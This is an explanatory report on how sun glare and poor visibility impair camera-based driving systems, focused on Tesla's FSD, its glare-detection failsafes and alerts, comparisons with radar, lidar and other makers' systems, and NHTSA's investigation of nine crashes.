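In the earlier example of a dark car under a veil, the camera received 4,700 cd/m² from the car and 5,000 from the road. If software correctly estimates the veil at 4,000 and subtracts it, the values return to 700 and 1,000, and the contrast rises from 0.06 to its original 0.30. An estimate of 4,200 would raise the contrast to 0.375 instead, which still leaves the car visible. The same error matters more in shade. The camera would receive 4,070 from a shaded car at 70 cd/m², and subtracting 4,200 would give the car an impossible negative brightness.

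Subtracting the veil also leaves its noise behind. Light arrives in separate photons, and their number varies randomly by roughly the square root of the average. If a pixel collects one electron for each cd/m², the difference of 300 electrons between the sunlit car and the road is about 9.5 times the noise without the veil but only 4.2 times the noise with it, even after a perfect subtraction.

For the shaded car, the difference of 30 falls from three times the noise to about half of it, so a single pixel would provide almost no information. Averaging 100 pixels reduces the noise tenfold, so a large shape could still stand out, but a detail covering four pixels would only about equal the noise even after averaging. Processing therefore helps most with large, nearby objects and least with distant ones, whose detection would give the driver more time.

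Saturated pixels are a different problem because they hold no contrast to restore. Alam and colleagues' method can estimate the total light from a saturated area by its effect on other pixels, but it cannot determine whether the area contained empty sky or a white van.

Software can fill such a gap using earlier frames, another camera or general patterns learned from road images. This may help, but the filled-in area is a prediction. A network could draw plausible empty road over a stopped car, and the image would look as clear as a correct one.

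### Tesla's "direct photon counting"

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the degradation glare causes in its camera system.

*Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare*, an article on the Tesla fan site Tesla North, explains that a normal camera can turn bright areas solid white when it converts sensor readings into a picture for people to look at. According to the article, Tesla instead feeds the readings directly to its neural networks. This need not involve a new kind of sensor because, as Alam and colleagues explain, most camera sensors already produce values proportional to the number of photons they receive.

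Running detection on raw sensor data instead of a finished image could preserve useful information. Suppose a sensor records a brightness range of a million to one, and the camera compresses it into the 256 levels of an ordinary image. With a standard gamma curve, which gives more levels to dark tones, the veiled car at 4,700 and the road at 5,000 would differ by only about 0.6 of a level, so they could receive the same value. In the raw data they would still be 300 units apart. Real cameras often adjust contrast separately in different parts of the image, so they may lose less, but the benefit of raw data is plausible.

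The network has to be trained on such data, however. When Alam and colleagues tested their software on images with gamma, logarithmic and linear encoding, gamma worked best. They attribute this to the training images, which also had gamma encoding. Switching an existing network to linear values, which are close to raw sensor data, can therefore make it perform worse. Tesla trains its own networks, so it could avoid this problem.

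Using raw data cannot undo the veil and noise that the lens and windscreen add before the sensor produces a number, nor can it restore any pixels that have saturated. Photon counting could therefore reduce the harm from glare, perhaps considerably, but measurements are needed to support a claim that it eliminates the harm.

On 9 May 2026, Elon Musk posted two images side by side. Tesla North describes one as washed out by the sun and the other, processed by Tesla's AI, as sharp, with cars and lane markings visible. If both came from the same exposure, the sensor recorded detail that the ordinary picture lost, and the pair would show the benefit of using raw data in that scene. Critics and supporters disagree about how much more the images prove.

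It is also unclear which cars have the feature. Tesla North reports that some owners of cars with Hardware 3, an older generation of Tesla's driving computer, still have trouble when the sun shines directly into the lens. These anecdotes do not show whether the cause is the computer, the cameras or the software version. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (September 2026) described version 15 as the next major release of FSD and reported that some robotaxis already used early v15 software. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, promised that version 15 would predict hazards earlier and react faster, but neither promise is specific to glare.

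Tesla has also applied for a patent on a glare shield, but the application does not show that the shield works or that any car has one. A shield can block light from outside the camera's view, a task that Alam and colleagues also leave to a simple hood. When the sun is just above the lane, a shield that blocked it would also block part of the road.

### What Tesla has not published

In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence that would settle much of this. The agency requested a technical description of photon counting, including how far it reduces or eliminates the effects of glare. It also asked which hardware and FSD versions have the feature, which could receive it, and how its performance differs between them. Finally, it requested test results from poor visibility and internal records of why Tesla developed the feature.

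NHTSA also asks for the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, which drivers could understand. Suppose FSD detected a stopped car at 150 metres in clear conditions and at 60 metres in glare. At 100 km/h, the time to reach it would fall from 5.4 seconds to 2.2. These distances are invented because Tesla has published no such comparison.

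For each crash that meets its criteria, NHTSA also asks whether the car had photon counting and whether photon counting would have improved detection. Tesla has said that an update to the software that recognises poor visibility, which is separate from photon counting, might have affected three of the nine crashes under investigation.

Tesla evidently has some measurements. It gave NHTSA a presentation on the subject in July 2025. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) says that the material contains data captured in low visibility with direct photon counting, and argues that publishing it would help competitors. The following month, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that Tesla had claimed confidentiality for an entire response in the same investigation, so there is no public version. Commercial secrecy may be legitimate,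 but it prevents outsiders from checking a safety claim that Tesla made in public.

Tesla's answers on detection distances were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA gave the company six more weeks, until 23 September, to answer questions on photon counting and several other subjects (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). No public version of these answers had appeared by early October.

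### The case for radar and lidar

The alternative to repairing a glared image is to add a sensor that does not depend on it. Each has its own weaknesses.

| Sensor | What it adds | In direct sunlight | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, lane lines, signs and signals | Can saturate or lose contrast | Depends on outside light and a clean view |
| Radar | Distance and speed from reflected radio waves | Little affected | Coarser outlines; cannot read lines or signals |
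| Lidar | Detailed distances from reflected laser light | Works, but sunlight can add noise | Fog and dust scatter its pulses |

Zhang and colleagues describe lidar as accurate regardless of the lighting. This is broadly true by day and night, but a lidar facing the sun receives infrared sunlight along with the reflections of its own pulses. Filters remove much of this sunlight, but faint reflections from dark or distant objects may still be lost in the noise. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, lists saturation of infrared sensors by sunlight as one cause of faulty depth readings. Its tests were at corridor scale, so they show that the problem exists but not how serious it is for a car.

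Jalopnik argues in *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar, and that a carmaker should use sensors that can outperform people. The argument is strong for radar in glare, because FSD failed to find a vehicle ahead in the crashes that NHTSA described. Whether radar would have prevented any of these crashes also depends on how the software would have used the reading.

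Musk's objection concerns that point. He wrote that Tesla switched off radar in cars that already had it because vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). In his view, a second sensor that often disagrees with a good camera adds confusion.

The objection has some merit. Suppose, as an invented example, that a radar reports a stationary object ahead 100 times. Five of the reports come from stopped cars and 95 from bridges, signs and other harmless objects. For one of these reports, the camera detects no car in the lane. If the camera misses only 1% of stopped cars in clear conditions, the chance that a car is there is about 1 in 1,900, and braking hard for every report would be dangerous.

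Suppose the camera misses 60% of stopped cars in glare. It would then miss three of the five, and the chance that a radar report the camera doesn't confirm comes from a real car would rise to about 1 in 33. That might justify slowing down, though perhaps not an emergency stop. With a better radar, where half the reports come from real cars, the chance in glare would be 37.5%.

Musk could therefore be right that an older radar made FSD worse on average, even if the same radar would have helped in glare. Most driving takes place without glare, so an average can hide a large benefit in glare. The benefit of additional sensors also depends on whether the car's software detects that the camera is impaired. Esfahani and Wang recommend that software rely more on lidar and motion sensors when glare appears. A system that gives every sensor the same weight in all conditions gains much less from having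 several.

Cost is a better argument against lidar than against radar. TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* notes that the robotaxi company Waymo and other developers use more expensive laser sensors. A robotaxi can spread that expense over many paid trips, which a private car cannot. But many ordinary cars already have radar for adaptive cruise control. Hardware prices also don't explain why Tesla disabled radars it had already installed, although supporting two versions of the software would have cost money.

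快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a report by the electric-car site Electrek, says that Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. It adds that he later wrote privately that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available. If this second-hand account is accurate, he objected to the radars of the time more than to combining sensors.

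During the first phase of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which might clarify what the company knew. In its July letter, NHTSA says the document appears relevant to changes in how FSD recognises poor visibility and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using only cameras. The agency asks for related messages, technical reports and test records, and for an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.

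Electrek (2026) links the document to Tesla's decision to remove radar in May 2021. The contents are not public, and the title could describe test results, a proposal to bring radar back or an account of a single incident. The test records would be more informative than the title, especially if they compare the same drives into the sun with and without radar.

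## How does a system notice that it cannot see, and when does it disengage?

A car that relies only on cameras has to detect from their output when they can't see. Its software can look for glare in the image or for signs that detection is failing. A car with radar can also compare the two sensors' readings. Each method misses some dangerous cases and reacts to some harmless ones. The maker then has to decide how readily and how loudly the car should warn the driver, and whether it should keep steering in the meantime.

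### Looking for glare in the image

The simplest check counts saturated pixels and reacts when their share of the image passes a limit. This takes little computation, but it ignores where those pixels are. On a two-megapixel camera with an 85-degree view, a car 50 metres ahead fills about 1,800 pixels. A saturated patch that size could hide the car while covering less than 0.1% of the image, whereas a bright sky could saturate a fifth of the image and hide nothing important. Software can give more weight to the area around the lane, but the count still misses veiling glare, which can make a car almost invisible without saturating any pixels.

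Low contrast is a better sign of a veil. Esfahani and Wang measured it in squares of 17 by 17 pixels, dividing the spread of luminance by its average. Glare also tends to be bright and colourless, so they combined all three properties in one map:

glare score = brightness × (1 − colour saturation) × (1 − contrast)

Colour saturation here means the strength of a colour, not whether a pixel has reached its limit. A patch with a brightness of 0.95, a saturation of 0.05 and a contrast of 0.10 scores 0.81. The side of a white van in full sun could get a similar score.

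Plain surfaces seem to cause trouble in real cars too. Tesla lists "monotonous environmental features", such as tunnel walls and highway dividers, among the conditions that can limit a camera's visibility, alongside dirt and bright sunlight. Tesla doesn't explain why it lists tunnel walls, which don't block the camera, but a likely reason is that an image with so little detail resembles the view through a covered lens.

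Gradual changes are harder to detect. Electrek claims that condensation can form between the lens and outer cover of Tesla's cameras, and that the system sometimes fails to detect it and keeps driving. If the claim is right, comparing each frame with the last few would work poorly as a check, because the condensation builds up too gradually for neighbouring frames to differ much.

A neural network can learn to recognise glare from labelled examples, without fixed rules about brightness or contrast. Esfahani and Wang's results show a trade-off between catching glare and avoiding false alarms. Their best network caught 76% of the glare, but only 45% of the pixels it marked were correct. Another version was correct for 51% of the pixels it marked but caught 65% of the glare. That version's overall accuracy of 90% is less informative, because most pixels in a typical image contain no glare and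 are easy to get right.

The training labels can also be a weakness, because if people mark the images that look bad to them, the network learns to judge appearance rather than whether the driving software can detect what is there. The software may still find every car in an ugly image, yet miss a pedestrian in shade in one that is only slightly pale. A maker could instead train the network on cases where detection failed, but labeling those cases requires another sensor or a later, clearer frame that shows what was there.

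### Watching for failed detection

Software can also monitor the detector's output, which usually includes a confidence score for each object. If the score for the car ahead falls from 0.9 to 0.3 while its distance stays the same, the image has probably got worse. A track that ends in the middle of the lane is a stronger sign because a car cannot simply vanish, although a lorry or the crest of a hill can hide it.

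Monitoring tracks comes closer to what matters for safety, but it works only if the software was already tracking an object. On an empty road, no track ends even if the camera is nearly blind. If glare is already present when a stopped car comes into range, the software may never detect the car, so there is no score that could drop. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, monitoring tracks might have helped where FSD lost a vehicle ahead, but not where it never detected one.

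Lane lines are a more constant reference because most main roads have them. If the software normally detects the lines up to 80 metres ahead and now detects them only up to 25, the camera may be the cause, but worn paint has the same effect. Confidence scores can also mislead, since a neural network may give a wrong answer a high score, especially on images unlike those it was trained on.

### Comparing sensors

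A second sensor can reveal an error that leaves no trace in the image. If radar detects an object in the lane and the camera doesn't, one of them is wrong. The software must then determine which, and with older radar the detected object is often a bridge or a sign. Two cameras facing the sun are less useful for this check because both may miss the same car. FSD has no radar reading to compare with its camera images.

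A detailed map can also help a system notice that its camera cannot see the lanes. General Motors' Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, combines cameras and radar with GPS and a map made with lidar, according to GMC's *Super Cruise* page. If the map contains three lanes and the camera finds none, the camera has probably missed them, unless roadworks have changed the road. GMC does not say whether Super Cruise makes this comparison.

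A system can also use the sun's calculated position to help detect glare. Esfahani and Wang describe a method by Andalibi and Chandler that combines this position with brightness, colour and contrast in the image. The method can find the sun itself but misses reflections, such as those from a wet road, and performs poorly when there are several light sources.

### From obstruction to disengagement

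The table lists the steps that NHTSA asks about in its July 2026 letter, with invented times for a car travelling at 100 km/h. The actions are ones a carmaker could choose, and Tesla has not published which of them FSD takes.

| Step | What the car may do | Time since obstruction | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction appears | Keep its speed and path, using a faulty picture of the road | 0 s | 0 m |
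| System recognises it | Change the exposure, run the wipers or rely less on that camera | 3 s | 83 m |
| System decides | Stay engaged, slow down or prepare to disengage | 4 s | 111 m |
| Alert begins | Show a message, sound a chime or both, while still steering | 4.5 s | 125 m |
| Control ends | Release the steering at once, or coast or brake first | 6.5 s | 181 m |

The driver in this example gets two seconds' notice of the disengagement. If the glare had hidden a stopped car 150 metres ahead, the alert would begin with 25 metres, or 0.9 seconds, left, and the driver's car would hit it before the system disengaged. If the system recognised the glare two seconds earlier and everything else took as long as before, the driver would have 81 metres, or 2.9 seconds. Each second saved in recognising the glare gives the driver another second to respond. A longer gap between alert and disengagement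 helps only if the alert comes early enough.

Part of the delay may be deliberate. Sunlight flickering through trees can trigger and clear a glare detector several times in a few seconds, so a maker may program the car to react only if the glare lasts. A two-second wait would prevent many pointless alerts, but a car at 100 km/h would travel 56 metres during that wait, even when the glare was serious.

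Disengaging is not always the safer choice. A system that stops steering as soon as it detects glare may hand the car to a driver who is dazzled or has her hands off the wheel. If it stays engaged, it keeps steering with a camera that may be unreliable. Slowing down while alerting the driver reduces both dangers, though a sudden slowdown on a motorway risks a collision from behind. NHTSA asks whether Tesla's response depends on how severe the condition is.

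The agency also asks which conditions FSD recognises but drives through, and which it cannot recognise at all. The second answer is essential for interpreting any times that Tesla supplies. If a system recognised 80 out of 100 obstructions, each within a second, its average recognition time would be under a second, but that average would exclude the other 20, for which the driver got no alert.

### Why most warnings can be false

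A detector that is usually right can still give mostly false warnings when the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose that one minute of driving in 1,000 needs a warning. The detector catches 95% of those minutes, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly warns in 1% of all the others. In 100,000 minutes of driving, the results would be:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes that need a warning | 95 | 5 | 100 |
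| Minutes that do not | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 warnings are correct, or about 9%. The general formula is

share of correct warnings = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of minutes that need a warning. A driver would get a false warning about every 100 minutes and a correct one about every 17.5 hours. After ten needless chimes in a row, she might reasonably expect the eleventh to be needless too.

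The maker can respond by making the detector less sensitive. If a higher threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the sensitivity to 70%, about 41% of the warnings would be correct. Drivers would be much happier, but the system would miss 30 of the 100 dangerous minutes instead of five, and drivers cannot notice a warning that never came. Complaints therefore push a maker towards fewer alerts even when that makes the system less safe.

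A maker could also replace the chime with a silent message, which would make the 999 false warnings less annoying but the 95 correct ones easier to miss. Another option is to use a quiet message when the detector's confidence is low and a loud one when it is high or the car ahead has just disappeared from the image. This helps only if higher confidence reliably indicates greater danger.

Better information can reduce both false warnings and missed ones. Suppose the car spends 2% of its driving time heading into a low sun, and every minute that needs a glare warning falls within that time. One in 20 of those minutes would then need a warning, and 83% of the same detector's warnings during them would be correct. The car could use a stricter threshold the rest of the time, though it would then be slower to recognise fog, dust or a reflection from an unexpected direction.

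The figures are invented, and in a real car it is harder to tell which warnings are false. A driver with her visor down may see the road well and dismiss a warning that was correct about the camera. *"All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better"* (InsideEVs) mentions videos in which direct sun on the cameras in a Tesla's door pillars triggers a "check camera" message although the lenses are clean. The owner may think the message is a mistake, but the sun can blind a clean camera.

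### What is known about Tesla's failsafes

Tesla introduced its degradation detection when it began to remove radar in mid-2021. According to NHTSA, Tesla started developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after reporting a fatal crash to the agency. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. When NHTSA opened the current phase of its investigation, it wrote that the system may fail "both as originally deployed and later updated".

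The July letter names two pieces of software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA does not explain how either works, but its questions suggest that both are trained classifiers. It asks for the size of their training and test data, how many of those examples contain fog, glare or dust, and the threshold at which each one reacts. It also requests counts of correct warnings, false alarms and misses, which outsiders could use to do the calculation above with real numbers. The legacy version is probably the 2021 system and the Ranker its replacement. The name "Ranker" could mean that the software ranks images by how badly the view has deteriorated, though that is a guess.

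NHTSA also asks whether Tesla changed the failsafes' thresholds because of photon counting. If the networks could now detect objects through glare that previously prevented it, the old thresholds would produce needless alerts, and raising them would make sense. But if Tesla overestimated the improvement, higher thresholds would remove warnings that drivers still need.

NHTSA also asks about changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause. For each change, it requests the effect on missed detections. Unnecessary braking is a hazard, but the benefit of reducing it has to be weighed against any increase in missed detections.

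For each crash, the agency wants the number of alerts that were visual, visual with sound, or "non-driver facing". The last category suggests that the car may record poor visibility internally without alerting the driver. If Tesla's logs contain such records, investigators could use them to tell whether the system failed to recognise glare or recognised it but didn't alert the driver. The first problem needs a better detector, while Tesla could correct the second by changing a rule.

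In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, which is the clearest evidence of a move towards softer alerts. NHTSA asks why Tesla made the change and whether it studied the effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. Tesla's reasons are not public.

A Not a Tesla App article about what may be the same change points to drivers' complaints as a plausible motive. In earlier software, a general "degraded" warning could trigger several audible alerts in quick succession. Ashok Elluswamy promised a fix in late October, apparently of 2024. The new message identified the affected camera and came with a notice on how to clear its view. Drivers could swipe the notice away or open a diagram of the camera's location.

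The new design gives the driver more useful information about a dirty lens, but it may be worse for glare. The driver cannot remove glare by cleaning the camera, and a diagram does not help someone who has only a few seconds to react. Without a chime, she will notice the message only if she looks at the screen, which a low sun may make hard to read. A silent message could be enough for a rear camera she hardly needs at that moment, but a blinded front camera at motorway speed calls for a stronger warning.

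Tangermann's *If You Pay Attention to Tesla's FSD Map on the Dashboard* retells a *Rolling Stone* reporter's test ride with a driver who, like Ross Gerber, described takeover alerts in low sun. The driver, Arthur Maltin, said that at sunset or sunrise FSD "will sometimes just put a big red warning on the screen". Maltin worked for a public relations firm representing the Dawn Project, which campaigns against FSD.

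These anecdotes come from critics, but they are believable because Tesla's own manual describes alerts for blinded cameras. They leave out cases where the system failed without a warning, since the driver had no alert to photograph.

NHTSA also gave Tesla until 23 September to provide the full list of driver alerts and describe the changes that reduced false detections, but did not extend the deadline for the timeline, the two failsafes or the colour change. None of these answers was public in early October either.

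### What the makers' manuals promise

Owner's manuals differ in how clearly they describe what happens in strong light. The table compares manuals for several model years, and later software may behave differently from what they describe.

| System | In strong light | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla cruise control and Autosteer | Unavailable while a front camera is blinded | Usually return when the camera can see again |
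| Tesla FSD | Performance can degrade significantly; no stated point of disengagement | No stated rule |
| Subaru EyeSight | May stop temporarily and show a message | Restarts automatically when conditions improve |
| GM Super Cruise | Needs clearly visible lane lines, which glare may hide; red alerts if it cannot continue | The driver has to switch it on again |
| Nissan X-Trail emergency braking | May be unavailable for pedestrians | Returns automatically |

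Tesla's rule for its simpler features is firmer than anything it states for FSD. In its FSD warning about direct sun, Tesla does not specify whether the system will slow down, warn the driver or disengage.

Tesla also has a separate alert for a hazy film on the windscreen. Tesla advises drivers to continue to their destination and, if the alert returns on the next drive without an obvious obstruction, to have the inside of the glass cleaned. This is sensible advice for a slow build-up of dirt, but the same film could matter within minutes when driving into a low sun.

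Subaru's EyeSight system stops temporarily when strong light from the front makes it difficult for its two cameras to detect objects. It displays a message and restarts by itself, according to a 2016 Subaru manual. According to a 2022 Forester manual on Manuals.online, the car must travel for a short time after conditions improve before the system restarts. This delay probably prevents the system from switching on and off repeatedly between patches of sun and shade.

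In a 2017 Crosstrek manual, Subaru warns that detection becomes more difficult in such conditions and that EyeSight "may" stop, so the system can also stay on with a weaker view of the road. Subaru also tells owners that whatever makes it hard for them to see ahead affects the cameras in the same way. This is a useful rule of thumb, and it makes the shared weakness clearer than a general warning about weather would.

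Super Cruise has the most detailed procedure for ending control. It engages only when lane markings are clearly visible, and GM gives glare as an example of what may obscure them. GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features* uses the term "red escalation" for the stage when the driver needs to take control. According to a 2022 Cadillac guide, a light bar on the steering wheel flashes red, and the car beeps or the seat pulses. The car coasts until the driver steers. If she does not respond to a further alert, which includes a voice prompt, the car steers and brakes gradually to a stop, and Super Cruise stays off until she restarts the car.

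Those alerts reach drivers who are not looking at the screen, and the coasting gives them a little more time. The procedure still depends on the car detecting the problem. Like Tesla, GMC tells drivers to be ready to take control even without a prompt. Cadillac's guide does not explain how the car would steer to a stop if glare hid the lane lines, though the map and radar might help.

Sunlight can also disengage Super Cruise by blinding the camera that watches the driver. The Truth About Cars' *Sunshine Can Sabotage Cadillac's Super Cruise; GM Reportedly Working On Fix* (2019) reported that direct sun could keep this infrared camera from detecting what the driver was doing, which forced the system to shut down. The site had also heard repeated complaints that Super Cruise did not always make clear why it was not operating.

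Sun could still interfere with driver monitoring six years later. GM's *Super Cruise Unavailable Message* (2025), a repair bulletin for 2022 to 2025 models, lists sun in the driver-facing camera and glare on the driver's face at dawn or dusk among the possible causes of the message. In another bulletin, GM (2024) told workshops to rule out the same causes when Super Cruise disengaged with the message "Looking Away Too Long", so a driver could get that message while watching the road.

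Because this camera faces backwards, sunlight can enter it from behind the car while the forward cameras have a good view. The system is then right to treat its view of the driver as unreliable, but it hands back control for a reason unrelated to the road. Ford's BlueCruise also checks the driver's gaze with a camera, so it could have the same weakness. Driving towards the sun is harder still, because sunlight on the driver's face can hide her eyes from this camera while glare hides the road from both her and the forward cameras.

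## What do the crashes under investigation show?

NHTSA is investigating nine crashes in which a Tesla on FSD entered sun glare, fog or dust. The crashes show that FSD can lose its view of the road without warning the driver in time, but not how often this happens or whether FSD does worse in glare than human drivers. Only one of the nine, a fatal collision in Arizona in November 2023, has a detailed public history.

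### The Arizona crash

The police account comes from an Associated Press report carried by KQED, a public broadcaster. A two-vehicle collision had blocked a lane of Interstate 17 near Rimrock, and two people in a Toyota 4Runner stopped to direct traffic around the wreck. The Tesla, a Model Y, hit the 4Runner and one of the two people, 71-year-old Johna Story, who died at the scene. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026), a republished Bloomberg article, adds that the Tesla was using FSD and hit Story at high speed, and that blinding sun glare had caused the earlier collision.

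NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, while the Arizona police put it just after 5 p.m. on 27 November. These are probably the same moment, since Arizona is seven hours behind universal time and 5 p.m. there is midnight on 28 November in universal time.

At 5 p.m. on that date, the sun at Rimrock was about two degrees above a level horizon and about 15 minutes from setting. From a car driving straight towards the sun on a level road, the roof of a vehicle stopped 100 metres ahead would have appeared less than two degrees below the sun. Stray light in a camera image is strongest near the light source, so a vehicle blocking the lane there would be in one of the worst parts of the image.

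In 2025, Bloomberg reconstructed the crash, partly from videos and photographs obtained through public-records requests. According to Carscoops, a car news site, video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight on the horizon obscuring the road ahead. The site says the video also shows warning signs. If so, the camera still captured part of the scene, although we can't tell from a recording what FSD's software could detect in it.

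The earlier collision complicates any comparison with human drivers, because other people had apparently just crashed because of the same glare. But a careful driver who cannot see the road slows down, and the Tesla was still travelling fast when it hit Story. NHTSA's published summary does not give the impact speed or specify whether the driver received an alert.

Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. Her lawyer told Bloomberg in 2026 that the case had settled, but the terms are secret and Tesla's lawyer did not respond to requests for comment. The settlement does not establish who was at fault, and it removed an unusual opportunity to examine FSD in open court. Engadget's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* notes that most earlier lawsuits concerned Tesla's simpler Autopilot system.

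### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. On 18 March 2026 it replaced it with an engineering analysis, EA26002, a deeper stage of investigation.

| | PE24031 at its opening | EA26002 at its opening |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Cars covered | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Alleged failure | Not reacting appropriately to reduced visibility | Not detecting the degraded view and warning the driver appropriately |

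The larger number of cars partly reflects two more model years. It also overstates how many cars drive with FSD, an option that owners may not have bought. NHTSA has separately asked Tesla how many of the cars have an active subscription.

The more important change is in the alleged failure. NHTSA first asked whether FSD reacted properly when visibility fell, which could include slowing down or steering safely. In the engineering analysis, it focuses on whether FSD detects that its view has deteriorated and alerts the driver in time to respond. Under this wording, a camera that the sun can blind is not necessarily defective if the car notices and warns the driver early enough.

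NHTSA had also investigated Autopilot for about three years, after Teslas using it hit parked emergency vehicles. According to KQED, the agency found 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths, and pressed Tesla into a recall to strengthen its checks on drivers' attention. Michael Brooks, head of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, said that NHTSA had previously held the driver responsible and was now examining the car. His description fits the 2024 wording better than the 2026 wording, which again focuses on the driver's chance to respond.

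Seven of the nine crashes came from reports that carmakers must file with NHTSA, and Tesla supplied the other two. NHTSA lists no owner complaints behind the engineering analysis. This offers limited reassurance, because a driver who never learned that the camera was blinded has no reason to complain about a missing warning and may blame herself or the sun.

NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related, but it is too early to count them with the nine as similar failures.

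### What NHTSA found

NHTSA's main finding is that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras "and/or" gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Because of the "and/or", readers cannot tell from this finding how many drivers got no warning and how many got one too late. NHTSA also does not say how long before the crash "immediately" was.

Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD did not detect the degraded view or did not alert the driver early enough to react. NHTSA adds that "in each of these crashes" FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected one. The phrase most naturally refers to the additional crashes, so it may not describe the Arizona collision, even though a stopped 4Runner was in the Tesla's path there.

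Losing track of a vehicle is a more serious problem than a late warning alone. A late warning does little harm if the road is empty or the software can still detect every obstacle. In the additional crashes, FSD's picture of the road was also wrong, so the car could not be relied on to brake for the vehicle ahead while the driver was still unaware of the danger.

Tesla estimates that its updated degradation detection "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents". Even in those three, the update might not have prevented a crash, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds in time. The estimate also suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six, which is a poor result for a fix aimed at this problem.

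The proportion is also too uncertain to apply to other drives. With three out of nine, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 70%, even if the nine were a random sample of all such crashes. They aren't, because NHTSA selected crashes in which something had already gone wrong, so cases in which a warning worked and the driver avoided a collision do not appear.

Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* argues that Tesla began to fix the problem only after reporting a fatal crash. The dates partly support this, because work on the update began the day after Tesla reported the Arizona crash. But that date does not show when Tesla's engineers first understood the problem. The internal records that NHTSA has requested could settle that.

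### Glare, fog or dust

The public summaries do not separate most of the crashes by cause. NHTSA described the first four as involving "conditions such as sun glare, fog, or airborne dust", without assigning a condition to each report.

| Group | Crashes | Published visibility condition |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, November 2023 | 1 | Sun glare |
| Other original reports | 3 | Glare, fog or dust, not separated |
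| Later carmaker reports | 3 | Not separated |
| Crashes supplied by Tesla | 2 | Not separated |

The nine crashes therefore cannot all be called glare crashes. They share an alleged failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, but a remedy for one condition may not work for another. For example, a car can predict the sun's position from the time and its own location, but it cannot predict a cloud of dust this way.

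The Independent's *Tesla owner says car in 'full self-driving mode' failed to detect* describes a crash in Camden, Ohio, on 8 May 2024, in which a Tesla on FSD approached a railway crossing in heavy fog while a freight train was passing. The car did not slow down, swerved at the last second and hit the crossing equipment. Tesla's crash report put its speed at about 60 mph (97 km/h) on a road with a 55 mph limit, according to NBC San Diego.

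The driver, Craig Doty, accepted responsibility but thought the car had failed to recognise the train. He also said that drivers become complacent because the system usually seems to know what it is doing. No public information links this crash to the nine, so it does not help fill the gaps in the table, but it shows how a driver can see that conditions are bad and still expect the car to handle them.

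For this investigation, NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility also excludes conditions that the car can correct for. Wipers can clear ordinary rain, headlights can deal with darkness, and the agency notes that a camera may handle bright light by adjusting its exposure. A low sun therefore matters to the investigation only when the system still cannot properly classify objects or the path ahead after such measures. Investigators need the car's data to establish this, because a bright sun in a dashcam video does not prove it.

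### Which crashes count

NHTSA's investigation can include crashes in which FSD disengaged before impact. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA defines a relevant crash as one in reduced visibility where FSD was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before the crash until it ended. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the first letter to Tesla in this case, set the period at 30 seconds.

The table compares both rules with a simpler one that counts only crashes in which FSD was still engaged at impact. The distances assume a steady 100 km/h.

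| FSD disengages | Distance to impact | Engaged at impact | 15-second rule | 30-second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds before | 22 m | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| 10 seconds before | 278 m | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| 20 seconds before | 556 m | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| 40 seconds before | 1,111 m | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The first row shows why a counting window is necessary. If a system disengages less than a second before a collision, the driver is formally in control at impact but has had no real chance to avoid it. A rule based only on the moment of impact would list the crash as manual driving.

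When NHTSA upgraded its earlier Autopilot investigation in June 2022, it reported on 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. This timing does not establish why the system disengaged, though some people read it as evidence that Tesla switched it off to keep crashes out of its statistics. A system may disengage because it has finally detected the obstacle or because emergency braking has begun, and switching off so late would not hide the crash from NHTSA under either rule.

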